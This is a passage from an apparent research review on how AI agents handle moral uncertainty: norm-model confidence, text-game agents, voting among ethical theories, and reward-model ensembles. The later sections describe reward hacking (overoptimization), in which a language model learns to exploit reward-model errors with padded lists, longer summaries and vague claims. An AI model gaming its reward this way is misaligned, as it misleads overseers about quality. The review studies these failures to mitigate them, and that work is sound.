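More recent models show the same overconfidence. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared models' probabilities with the proportions of people choosing each action. The Claude 4.5 and GPT series agreed well with people's usual choices, but at most about 20% of their judgments were close to evenly split, compared with 60% for people. They were confident even where their preferences departed from the human consensus. The paper attributes the indecision of some other models to randomness in their answers rather than to moral ambiguity. A model could therefore match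 the human share of near-even judgments while being unsure about the wrong scenarios, so that share is not enough to judge a model by.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found a similar pattern in detailed real-life dilemmas. Models matched human judgments where people largely agreed but didn't capture the range of judgments where people disagreed. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) found the same thing outside morality. Models and people labelled the emotions in short texts, and the distance between their label distributions grew as people disagreed more. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the distance for GPT-5.4-mini rose from 0.448 on texts where the annotators all agreed to 0.654 where they all disagreed, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 it rose from 0.537 to 0.644.

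### Doubt that belongs to the model

Models differ in how unsure they are, but much of the difference has little to do with the question. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) gave 32 open-weight models dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The dilemmas covered nine dimensions, such as more lives against fewer, young against old, and swerving against staying on course, with 1,000 scenarios for each.

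Confidence varied more between models than between dimensions. Most Gemma models were confident about nearly everything, and the Llama models about much less. People strongly prefer saving more lives but are almost evenly divided about whether the car should swerve, yet most models were about equally confident on both questions. A designer therefore can't reuse one model's confidence threshold for another, and even within one model, high confidence is weak evidence that people agree.

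Kwon and colleagues also tried to make the models less confident with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the connections inside a model as it answers. They measured how strongly each of the nine dimensions affected a model's choices, then calculated the distance between these results and the human figures from the Moral Machine, a large online survey. With 10% dropout, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to the human figures, seven moved further away and one stayed the same.

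| Model | Distance without dropout | Distance with 10% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.703 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.808 | 1.300 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.419 | 1.419 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.958 | 1.066 |

A model can move closer to people in this way without any information about where they disagree. Suppose being young raises a person's chance of being spared by 20 percentage points in human choices and by 80 in a model's. Random noise that halves the model's preference to 40 points brings the model closer to people. If both preferences had been 60 points, the same noise would have moved it further away. Kwon and colleagues found that dropout could worsen the match on age and on humans versus pets, which are among the strongest human preferences in the Moral Machine. They also warn that the added noise makes individual decisions less predictable, which may be undesirable when the stakes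 are high.

Kwon and colleagues link the improvement to a rise in "mutual information", which is the entropy of the average answer minus the average entropy of the separate answers. For example, if a model gives the first option a probability of 0.9 in one answer and 0.1 in another, the average is 0.5, with an entropy of 1. Each answer has an entropy of 0.47, so the mutual information is 0.53. Research on model uncertainty usually compares answers from different versions of a model to the *same* scenario, so this result would be a sign of model uncertainty. Kwon and colleagues average over *different* scenarios, so the same result may simply mean that the model spared the larger group both times, once by choosing the first option and once by choosing the second.

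Their mutual information thus measures how much the model's answer depends on the scenario, and an agent could not use it to decide whether to ask about a particular case. The average entropy within scenarios is closer to what an agent needs, but it hardly changed under dropout. It is therefore doubtful that the models became less confident about individual cases, although Kwon and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced overconfidence. To estimate model uncertainty, they would have had to compare repeated runs of each scenario, as Tjomsland and colleagues did with their Bayesian network.

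*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the more a model's verdicts on a post varied between runs, the more often its verdict changed when the post was altered. The study tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek V3 on 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum behind Scruples and nearly 30,000 altered versions of them. The researchers measured variation as the entropy of a model's verdicts over 14 runs on the original post. They then compared the verdict on each altered version with the verdict from one further run on the original, which they had left out of the entropy calculation.

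A household robot could use this to detect when its verdict depends on how it has described the scene. The paper also treats high-entropy posts as open to several plausible judgments, but this test does not establish that, because it compares the model only with itself. A post may produce unstable verdicts because people would disagree about it, or because it is long and confusing.

Another approach is to have one model play many different people, such as a strict host, a relaxed student and a retired teacher. If it plays them convincingly, the spread of their answers might show where real people differ. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested whether answers varied more between such personas in scenarios where people were more divided. The scenarios set a culture's expectations against a person's own preferences, a conflict much like that of a guest deciding whether to object to a noisy robot. The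 personas did give different answers, but the correlations were low, so their answers did not reliably vary more in the scenarios that people found contentious.

### Training on disagreement

The results with soft labels in Scruples suggest training models on the full range of human answers as a remedy. Dickerson and colleagues tried a version of this. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on the first 30 of 40 kidney decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on the last 10. With the coin available, Qwen-3-14B's accuracy in predicting a person's decision rose from 45.23% to 65.83%. A simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 64.40%, so the gain probably came more from the data than from the language model's prior knowledge of morality.

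None of the four models flipped the coin before fine-tuning, and all did so often afterwards. But more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they made a choice in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models learned to express indecision without learning when it is appropriate.

That conclusion may be too harsh, because the models had no information about whose decision they were predicting. Suppose a quarter of people flip the coin for every pair of patients. A model that also flipped it a quarter of the time would be wrong on 75% of its flips and miss 75% of the human ones, even though it matched the split among people exactly. A fairer test would compare, for each pair, the share of people who flip the coin with the model's probability of flipping it.

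*Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) proposes training of this kind for tasks such as judging opinions in text. The model first learns from examples to recognise signs of likely disagreement. A second stage rewards it for stating a confidence close to the proportion of annotators who chose the same label. If 60% of annotators chose a label, the model gets a higher reward for naming it with 60% confidence than with 95%.

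This would help with ambiguous cases, but at the vigil the forecast of disagreement could be wrong. The agent would still need the separate estimate of reliability that Baan and colleagues recommend, which the spread of the Dirichlet distribution was meant to supply.

Prompting is an easier option because it does not require access to the model's weights, so a designer could use it with a commercial model. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* introduces a prompting technique that encourages the model to consider a wider range of values before it answers, and this substantially narrowed the gap between the model's judgments and people's. As with dropout, though, the average match can improve simply because every answer becomes less one-sided. An agent needs the extra doubt to appear in the cases that divide people, and a better average does not show that it does.

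### From measured doubt to behaviour

No agent acts in any of these studies, so they can't measure how much harm an agent would do by relying on a poor estimate of disagreement. Suppose half of all people would object to vacuuming in some scene. One norm model gives objection a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.05. Cross-entropy penalises them equally, since both are equally far from the correct 0.5. With the losses used earlier and nobody available to ask, the robot refuses if it uses the first model, for an expected loss of 5, and vacuums if it uses the second, for an expected loss of 50. If it can ask a faultless human, it still refuses with the first model, but with the second it asks, for a loss of 2. Which model leads to the greater loss therefore depends on whether the robot can ask.

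An overconfident model may also be good enough if its scores fall in the right order. Suppose it gives divided scenes scores between 0.01 and 0.03, and harmless scenes scores below 0.001. It is badly calibrated on the divided scenes, but a designer with some labelled scenes could set a threshold of 0.005 and have the robot ask about nearly all of them. A model with high cross-entropy could still order scenes this well. The low correlations in *Whose Norms?* are more worrying, because changing the threshold can't correct scores that are in the wrong order.

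The scenarios also come with the relevant facts already picked out and put into a few sentences and, in most of these tests, with only two options. An agent would have to do much of this work itself. A robot has to notice the photograph and the candles before they can affect its norm model's uncertainty. If its description mentions only "guests sitting quietly", the model will judge a different scene, and its confidence may be justified for that scene.

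Even an agent that could predict disagreement perfectly would have to decide what to do about it. GRACE, a system for robots in social settings, predicts which scenes people will disagree about, but when a robot's guests are divided, it still has to choose whom to ask and whose answer to follow.

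## Experiments with agents guided by moral scores

To see how errors in a moral score affect behaviour, researchers have to build the score into an agent. Most of these agents play text games or move around small simulated grids. Some get their scores from a single norm model, while others combine judgments based on several ethical theories.

### Jiminy Cricket: the raw score against a cut-off

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) ran the closest test of a raw norm score in their paper *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* They annotated the source code of 25 text adventures, mostly from the 1980s, so that the games record every morally significant action. They rated the severity of harm to others as 1 for acts such as trespassing or lying, 2 for acts such as theft, and 3 for acts such as killing a person. An agent's immorality score is the sum of these severities over an episode of up to 100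 actions.

At each step, the language model GPT-2 proposes a list of actions. A network trained by Q-learning then estimates Q, the future game reward to expect from each one. The agent picks at random but strongly favours high values, so a lead of 3 points makes an action about 20 times as likely as its rival. The norm model is a RoBERTa-large trained on ETHICS, with 63.4% accuracy on the harder test set. It gives each action a norm score, f, which changes Q in one of two ways:

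- with a cut-off, Q′ = Q − γ·1[f > τ]
- with the raw score, Q′ = Q − γ·f

The term 1[f > τ] equals 1 if the score is above the cut-off τ, and 0 otherwise. Hendrycks and colleagues set γ to 10, which in practice bans any action that scores above the cut-off.

Suppose one action has a Q of 5 and a norm score of 0.45, and another has a Q of 2 and a norm score of 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.5, neither is penalised and the first wins by 5 to 2. With the raw score, the first falls to 0.5 and the second to 1.5, so the second wins. (The cut-off in the experiments was lower, at 0.39, and would have banned the first action.)

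| Use of moral information | Immorality | Share of game completed | Immorality per percentage point completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68% | 0.85 |
| Raw score | 2.42 | 3.08% | 0.79 |
| Cut-off | 1.90 | 3.64% | 0.52 |
| Perfect labels | 0.13 | 3.52% | 0.04 |

The cut-off reduced immorality from 3.13 to 1.90, or by 39%, and barely affected progress in the games. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, probably from dividing the difference by 1.90 instead of 3.13, which gives about 65%. Elsewhere it reports a fall from 0.054 to 0.040 as 34% instead of 26%, apparently because of the same mistake.

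The raw score did worse on both measures. Relative to its progress, the agent using the raw score behaved only slightly better than with no norm model. The cut-off led to less immorality than the raw score in 18 of the 25 games, more in five and the same amount in two, but three games (*Deadline*, *Moonmist* and *Suspect*) account for about two-thirds of the average difference.

Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the cut-off's advantage over the raw score to noise in the norm model. If two harmless actions have scores of 0.05 and 0.25, the raw rule subtracts 2 more points from the second for no good reason, while the cut-off treats them alike. In theory, the raw score should do better if f is the true probability of a violation and γ is the loss from one. Q − γ·f would then be the expected-loss rule without the option to ask, and a cut-off would only discard information. The result is good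 evidence against feeding an uncorrected norm score into an agent's choices.

But the comparison gave the cut-off an advantage. The researchers used labelled actions from the same games to choose 0.39, so that it would flag 10% of the harmless ones, but did not use those labels to correct the raw scores. They also kept γ at 10 for both rules. An action with a score of 0.6 therefore lost 10 points under the cut-off but only 6 under the raw rule, which may explain some of the extra immorality. A fairer test would calibrate the scores on the labelled actions and try several values of γ.

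The experiment also does not test the other ways of handling doubt. It used only one norm model, so there was no spread between models' scores to measure. The agent could not ask anyone, and the cut-off had the same effect on a score of 0.38 as on one of 0.01.

An ensemble of similar models might not have helped much, because the norm model was given only the action, in a sentence such as "I take lamp.", with no description of the room or the lamp's owner. Several models given the same sentence could all miss a theft and give it similarly low scores.

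False alarms also did less damage than they would in a home, because a player in a text game can usually try something else, while a household robot that wrongly refuses to vacuum leaves the floor dirty. The norm model rated a randomly chosen immoral action as worse than a harmless one only 72.5% of the time. If 2% of proposed actions were immoral and the cut-off caught half of them, about nine in ten of the banned actions would be harmless.

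The result with perfect labels suggests how far immorality could fall if the agent had better moral judgments. An agent that could ask a faultless human before every action would behave the same way, with 96% less immorality than an agent with no norm model. Nobody has measured how much of this reduction an agent could get from, say, five questions per episode.

"Perfect" labels are identical to those used for scoring. Students wrote these labels, marking an action as immoral if there was a reason against it in at least one of several ethical traditions, even if other considerations might outweigh that reason. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed crowdworkers 210 of the labelled situations, and the workers judged 81% of them morally significant. An agent with perfect labels therefore also avoids some actions that ordinary people may not consider moral matters.

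### Voting among moral theories

Some agents consult several moral viewpoints instead of one norm model. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained agents whose credence, or degree of belief, is divided among ethical theories. They used a form of utilitarianism, which counts everyone harmed, and a form of deontology, which counts only the harm the agent causes. In the simplest task, a runaway trolley is about to hit X people, and the agent can divert it onto one bystander.

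The most obvious way to combine the theories is to multiply each one's score for an action by the agent's credence in that theory, add the results, and choose the action with the highest total. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. If the agent has a credence of 0.5 in each theory, and diverting the trolley scores −1 under both while doing nothing scores −X under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, the totals are −1 for diverting and −X/2 for doing nothing. The agent therefore diverts the trolley if X is above 2. If diverting scores −10 under deontology instead, the agent diverts only if X is above 11. The threshold changes even though both versions of deontology rank the actions in the same order, and there is no agreed way to convert broken duties into numbers of people harmed.

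Ecoffet and Lehman therefore tested two voting schemes designed to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence. In Nash voting, each theory has the same budget of votes for each episode, and its votes are multiplied by its credence. A separate network casts each theory's votes and learns in competition with the others. In an episode with only one decision, each network casts all its votes for the action its theory ranks highest. With credences of 0.51 and 0.49, the first theory then always wins, however much is at stake under the second. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and did not know the stakes of the second, the networks saved some votes for it, and the stakes affected the outcome.

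In variance voting, the agent takes each theory's scores, subtracts their average and divides by their typical spread, so the choice of units no longer matters. The example below adds a third option, pushing a large man in front of the trolley. Diverting the trolley now harms two people, while doing nothing harms ten. For simplicity, the agent in the example always faces this same decision.

| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Utilitarian vote | Deontological vote | Total at equal credence |
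|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

In the experiments, variance voting chose to divert the trolley, a compromise that neither theory ranked first, when the credences in the two theories were fairly close. Nash voting almost never did, because it chose the option ranked first by whichever theory had more credence.

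Variance voting has a different flaw, which is that adding an option neither theory favors can change the agent's choice. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism diverts the trolley onto one person when the only alternative is letting it hit five. If the agent can also press a "doomsday" button, which utilitarianism scores at −300 and deontology at −10, it does nothing instead. Nearly all of utilitarianism's voting strength now goes against the button, leaving little for the choice between one victim and five. Arrow's theorem, a classic result about elections, implies that some such flaw is unavoidable. A deterministic voting rule that ignores irrelevant options and never picks an option everyone ranks below another must let a single voter decide everything.

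Choosing a theory for each decision at random, with probability proportional to credence, avoids Arrow's theorem but is dangerous. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% favours shutting down the internet, an agent that draws a theory 1,000 times has a 63% chance of following that theory at least once. If a language model's answers vary, an agent that asks it for one moral verdict per step and acts on that verdict runs a similar risk.

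These experiments show how the voting rules behave, but not whether people would approve of the resulting choices. Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the scores themselves, and they trained each variant only once because they meant their plots to be qualitative. Training with Nash voting was often unstable.

### When one theory dominates

When an agent adds up scores weighted by credence, a theory with extreme scores can determine the choice, however little credence it has. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot with time to enter one of two rooms. The right-hand room contains one collapsed person, and the left-hand room has a 50% chance of containing four. Under utilitarianism, going left scores −1 and going right scores −2, based on the expected number of people not saved. Under deontology, the robot has a duty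 to save the person in plain danger, and going left scores −10,000 while going right scores −1,000.

The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in deontology. The weighted totals are −100.99 for the left-hand room and −11.98 for the right-hand one, so it goes right, even though utilitarianism favors the left. It would make the same choice at any credence in deontology above about 1 in 9,000.

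Szabo and colleagues prove that, under this rule, some theory can always dominate in this way, however small its credence. The same is true of maximin, which judges each action by the lowest score that any theory gives it. They propose two alternatives:

- The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme scores at each end, up to a chosen share of credence, *k*. If *k* is 0.1, the robot ignores deontology and goes left. Theories with a combined credence of *k* or less can no longer dominate, but theories with slightly more still can.
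- The highest median picks the action with the best middle score, weighted by credence. No minority can dominate systematically, but a theory with a credence above 0.5 always gets its way, whatever is at stake for the others.

Variance voting would also send the robot left, because with only two options each theory's votes would be 1 and −1, and the credences would decide. But Szabo and colleagues argue that normalising the scores isn't a solution, because under some theories the stakes really are enormous. An absolute ban on torture, for example, is meant to outweigh almost any benefit. Whether domination is a fault therefore depends on whether a huge score reflects an arbitrary choice of units or a real claim about how much is at stake.

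The same issue arises with an ensemble of norm models, although their scores can't go above 1. Suppose four models give vacuuming a norm score of 0.01 and a fifth gives it 0.6. The average is 0.13. When nobody is available to ask, the robot refuses above 0.09, so the fifth model alone has stopped it. The median is 0.01, and a robot that used it would vacuum. The median is better if the fifth model is unreliable, but if that model is the only one that has learned anything about vigils, the median discards the only warning. A trimmed mean or median therefore suits a robot meant to follow the majority of its models much better than one meant to detect gaps in what its models have learned.

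*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) avoids weighted sums by ranking moral theories instead of giving them credences. Its planner evaluates each action in hindsight from each of its possible outcomes. An outcome counts against the action if it violates a theory and another action would have had a lower probability of violating that theory. The planner chooses the action least likely to lead to an outcome that counts against it.

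In their example, a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it will regret missing the chance to save lives. If it researches the drug and fails, it has nothing to regret, because it accepted a reasonable risk. They tested the method on a single dilemma, whether a diabetic who has lost his insulin may steal a neighbour's.

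### Merging five viewpoints into a reward

*Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) describes AMULED, a system that gets its moral judgments from a language model. AMULED first trains an agent on its ordinary task, then prompts GPT-4o-mini to judge the available actions from five viewpoints: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics. The judgment from each viewpoint is a set of probabilities, one for each action, that sum to 1. AMULED merges the five sets into one and uses the result as a reward to train the agent further, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour.

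The merging uses a method for combining readings from faulty sensors. It measures how far each viewpoint's probabilities are from the others' and gives less weight to outliers. It also gives more weight to undecided viewpoints, which spread their probability widely. It then takes the weighted average of the five viewpoints' probabilities and combines it with itself four times by Dempster's rule, part of the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence. When every probability refers to a single action, this means raising each average to the fifth power and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

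Suppose three viewpoints give waiting a probability of 0.9 and vacuuming 0.1, while the other two give the reverse. The plain average for waiting is 0.58. Reducing the weight of the minority raises it to 0.65, and Dempster's rule then raises it to 0.96, which is near certainty despite the three-to-two split. Even if all five viewpoints gave waiting only 0.6, the merged value would be 0.88.

The five viewpoints come from one language model, and they answer different questions, since each gives its own theory's recommendation. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five independent sensors that had each detected the same fault. A sharp preference may still be useful as a training reward, which has to steer the agent toward something, but it would mislead an agent that used it as a measure of doubt when deciding whether to ask a human.

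Dubey and colleagues tested AMULED on two toy tasks. In one, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid to fetch milk and should pass five crying babies to comfort them without disturbing six sleeping ones. In the other, a car avoids collisions while rescuing grandmothers trapped in traffic. In the milk task, AMULED learned the moral goals almost perfectly, although a reward written by hand did even better. In the driving task, the handwritten reward led to more rescues but also to excessive collisions and lane changes. AMULED balanced the two goals better, although it had more collisions than the agent trained only to drive.

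The researchers also tried replacing the merging method with a majority vote, a plain average or the highest belief of any viewpoint. AMULED mostly did best on the moral goals, except for avoiding lane changes, though using the highest belief came close in the milk task. We can learn little about moral disagreement from these results, because the researchers fixed the goals in advance and few people would dispute a goal such as letting a baby sleep. The "human" feedback used for comparison came from programs that followed set rules, and no people judged the agents' behaviour.

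Some of the remaining errors came from how the model chose its moves rather than from its moral judgment, so a better way of combining ethical theories would not fix them. GPT-4o-mini sometimes wrote that a baby was sleeping to the right and that disturbing it would be wrong, but still chose to go right because the milk was in that direction. Going up would have brought the robot just as close to the milk.

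### Doubt about theories and doubt about people

Doubt about which moral theory is right differs from doubt about what people would say. Suppose a perfect survey finds that 70% of people would divert the trolley. An agent with this result would know what people would say, but could still be unsure whether the majority was right. At the vigil, by contrast, most moral theories, including utilitarianism and deontology, imply that the robot should keep away from mourners, but the robot doesn't know whether these guests are mourning and would mind the noise. It could find out by asking a guest, though the guest couldn't settle which theory is right.

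A credence can express either kind of doubt. Ecoffet and Lehman treat it as the degree to which the agent or its designer believes a theory, although they also suggest setting it by surveying the people affected. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, treat it as the share of people who endorse the theory, so it measures human disagreement.

Szabo and Modgil also propose adjusting credences to the circumstances, separately for each action. If a robot has too little time to predict an action's consequences, it should give utilitarianism less credence when judging that action. This can lead the robot to choose an action that every theory ranks lower. Suppose two actions score 10 and 9 under utilitarianism, and 2 and 1 under deontology. Both theories rank the first action higher. But if the robot's credences in utilitarianism and deontology are 0.1 and 0.9 for the first action,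 and 0.5 each for the second, the totals are 2.8 and 5, so the robot chooses the second.

They defend this result as a variation on Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. But it seems odd that doubt about a prediction gives more weight to a theory whose scores happen to be lower. The robot could instead keep the weights fixed and move the doubtful score toward the average, as in Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse.

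Confusing the two kinds of doubt could also lead an agent to ask about the wrong cases. In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that assigns moral dilemmas to 15 ethical theories and reports how widely its probabilities are spread. They suggest sending the most uncertain cases to a human. But a wide spread means only that several theories fit the case. A gratuitous murder could have a wide spread even though every major theory condemns it. The spread also depends on a setting the researchers chose, which cut its average from 1.66 to 0.61. They did not test the idea with an agent.

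### Few agents use a norm model's doubt

Very few agent experiments from 2025 and 2026 seem to use a norm model's uncertainty directly, and none of those described here does. Batzorig and colleagues left their filter's uncertainty term out of their simulations. *MoralReason* (2025) trains language-model agents on 680 highly ambiguous scenarios to apply a chosen ethical theory consistently. *Persona Dynamics* (2025) uses the Jiminy Cricket games and adjusts the agent's action values in a similar way, but with a classifier of personality traits instead of a norm model.

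*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an adviser, also called Jiminy, for conflicts between stakeholders such as a family, a manufacturer and the legal system. It first checks whether their arguments settle the conflict, then combines their norms, and only as a last resort applies rules about whose view takes precedence. The paper also gives a formula that scores a judgment as pros/(pros + cons). The score is ½ both when the arguments are evenly balanced and when there are none.

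The closest experiments come from neighbouring fields. Researchers have trained agents with ensembles of reward models, which score behaviour in general rather than its morality specifically. A method called MORAL learns how to weigh several norms from people's comparisons of examples of an agent's behaviour.

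## Experiments on ensembles and pessimistic scores

Most of the controlled evidence on ensembles comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers according to learned human preferences. Applying these results to norm models is an inference. Both kinds of model learn from people's judgments and can be wrong about unfamiliar cases, so their ensembles probably fail in similar ways. But a reward score has no fixed zero, while a norm score is a probability that an agent can compare with a threshold. The size of an improvement with reward models may therefore be a poor guide to the size of the improvement with norm models.

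### Building and combining an ensemble

The simplest way to make an ensemble is to train the same model several times on the same data with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the examples. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, starting every member from the same pretrained language model. Giving each member different data would make them less alike, but also less accurate because each would learn from fewer examples, so they used the full dataset for all of them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also varied the seed for pretraining, the earlier and much more compute-intensive stage in which a model learns from general text.

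Running several large models also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested two designs that need less. Three separate reward models with 7 billion parameters each have 21 billion in total. In the first design, the three share one body and differ only in their output layers, which keeps the total close to 7 billion. The second design also gives each member an adapter, a small set of extra weights that slightly changes how the shared body works, so the members can differ more.

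The system then combines the members' scores into one. It can use the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the members. Coste and colleagues' penalty is a chosen weight times the variance of the scores, and Zhang and colleagues' is a weight times the standard deviation. The lowest score and the penalised mean are both pessimistic scores.

Suppose five reward models score two actions for the household robot, with higher scores being better.

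| Rule | Vacuum now (9, 8, 8, 7, 3) | Dust the shelves (7, 6, 6, 6, 5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 6 | Vacuum |
| Lowest score | 3 | 5 | Dust |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 6.56 | 5.96 | Vacuum |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 4.8 | 5.8 | Dust |
| Mean − 0.5 × standard deviation | 5.95 | 5.68 | Vacuum |

With the variance penalty, the choice flips at a weight of 0.25, but that figure depends on the units. If every score were divided by 10, the variance would shrink by a factor of 100, and the choice would flip at 2.5. The weight on the standard deviation wouldn't change.

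Using the lowest score doesn't require choosing a weight, but it becomes more cautious as the ensemble grows. If the members' errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 20 is 1.87 below.

Reward models in an ensemble also need a common scale before their scores can be compared. They learn from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to all of a model's scores for that prompt changes none of its predictions. One member could therefore have the lowest score every time just because of an arbitrary offset. Eisenstein and colleagues discourage this by training each model so that the two scores in a comparison add up to roughly zero. Norm models that return probabilities already share a scale.

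High norm scores are bad, so for a norm model the pessimistic rules take the highest score or add the penalty to the mean. The five scores at the vigil have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.32, so adding one standard deviation gives 0.82. In the room with the two old friends, all five scores are 0.5, so the pessimistic score is also 0.5. The penalty therefore rises with model uncertainty but not with human disagreement, as long as every ensemble member has learned how people's judgments are split.

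### How a search finds a model's errors

In a single choice judged by expected loss, only the average score matters, but pessimism can help when a system searches for high scores. The simplest search, best-of-n, generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose one in every 1,000 answers is a bad one that the reward model wildly overrates. A set of ten answers has about a 1% chance of including such an answer, while a set of 12,500 almost certainly includes at least one.

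Suppose one of five models scores a bad answer at 30 while the other four correctly score it at 2. Its mean score is 7.6, which beats a good answer that all five score at 7. Under the lowest-score rule, the bad answer gets 2 and loses. It could win only if all five models overrated it. If each model independently overrated one answer in 1,000, this would happen once in 10¹⁵ answers. Real models' errors overlap, so it would be more common in practice.

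Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model repeatedly so that its answers score higher. Real quality often rises at first and then falls, as the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too high. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking. They usually counter it by penalizing the language model for drifting too far from its original version.

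### Early results in favour of pessimism

Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label the better answer in each pair, trained much smaller reward models on those labels, and then used the gold model again to score the final answers. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each ensemble normally had five members.

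When best-of-n chose from up to 12,500 answers, all three rules beat the average single model, raising the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Using the lowest score or the variance penalty produced no overoptimization, but using the mean did when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small drift penalty, with a weight of 0.01, prevented overoptimization without a notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered quality significantly. With noisy labels, the variance among the ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean score, but only about 20% during training with the variance penalty. This suggests that training on the mean let the language model drift toward answers that only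 some members overrated.

The results did not depend much on careful tuning. Most reasonable penalty weights worked, and an ensemble of four did about as well as one of five, though one of three did noticeably worse.

However, flipped labels are a poor substitute for human disagreement. If a random quarter of the labels are wrong, the better answer is still more likely to win each comparison, so more data would reveal which answer is better, which it would not do in an ambiguous case.

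Zhang and colleagues found less benefit from pessimism. They tested ensembles of three reward models, using both best-of-n with up to 200 answers and reinforcement learning, and had GPT-4 compare the results with a baseline. The ensembles beat single reward models, but subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean did about as well as using the mean alone. A search of 200 answers probably finds fewer of the rare errors that pessimism guards against than a search of 12,500. Three scores also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

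The designs that need less memory worked well. Ensembles whose members had adapters matched three separate models in best-of-n. They also did best in reinforcement learning, where the researchers could not run three separate models for lack of memory.

### Errors that the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one with five random seeds for every task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time on two of the three tasks. Models from the same pretraining run tended to score each other's top answers too highly, so an ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed misses many errors.

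One task was to summarise Reddit posts. When the largest of these reward models were used singly, the summaries they chose beat the original language model's output 85.3% of the time on average, as judged by a still larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles whose members had different fine-tuning seeds and 90% for those whose members had different pretraining seeds. Across the experiments, taking the mean score was usually the best rule or close to it. Taking the lowest score was worse overall, although the pessimistic rules did slightly better than the mean with the smaller models on this task.

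Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that the ensemble members shared. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training with the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were. The Reddit summaries doubled in length. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

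Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles behave far from their training data. Disagreement among the members is a good sign of uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers, but further away the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so they disagree little where uncertainty should be greatest. The plots of these habits show only ensembles that used the mean. Only three of the five members, when used alone, raised the share of lists to about half, so a pessimistic rule might have resisted the lists better, but it could not have corrected an error that all the members made.

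The same failure could occur at the vigil. If five norm models had all learned that quiet guests rarely object to a robot, they might all return 0.05. The mean, the highest score and the penalised mean would then all be 0.05, and the robot would vacuum if nobody were available to ask.

### Newer estimates of uncertainty

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles with other ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. It tests four methods: 20 small output networks on one shared language model, eight adapters, repeated runs with dropout, and a Bayesian output layer, which treats the weights of the last layer as uncertain. Each method gives every answer a range of plausible scores, and a comparison between two answers counts as confident if their ranges don't overlap. A good method makes many confident comparisons that are right and few that are wrong.

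The Bayesian layer, which needs only one model, did best in most settings but performed worse than the small output networks on one training dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and the methods that kept this model fixed did much better when it had already been trained to judge answers. Results improved less and less as the models grew, which the paper attributes to greater overconfidence in larger models. The paper doesn't test what happens when a system searches for high scores, the setting where Eisenstein and colleagues found the shared errors.

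Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, tested pessimism in a search over possible answers. They calculated a confidence interval for each answer's reward, rather than using an ensemble, and chose the answer with the highest lower bound. They trained the reward model on 42,306 comparisons from a dataset with 1,500 participants in 75 countries.

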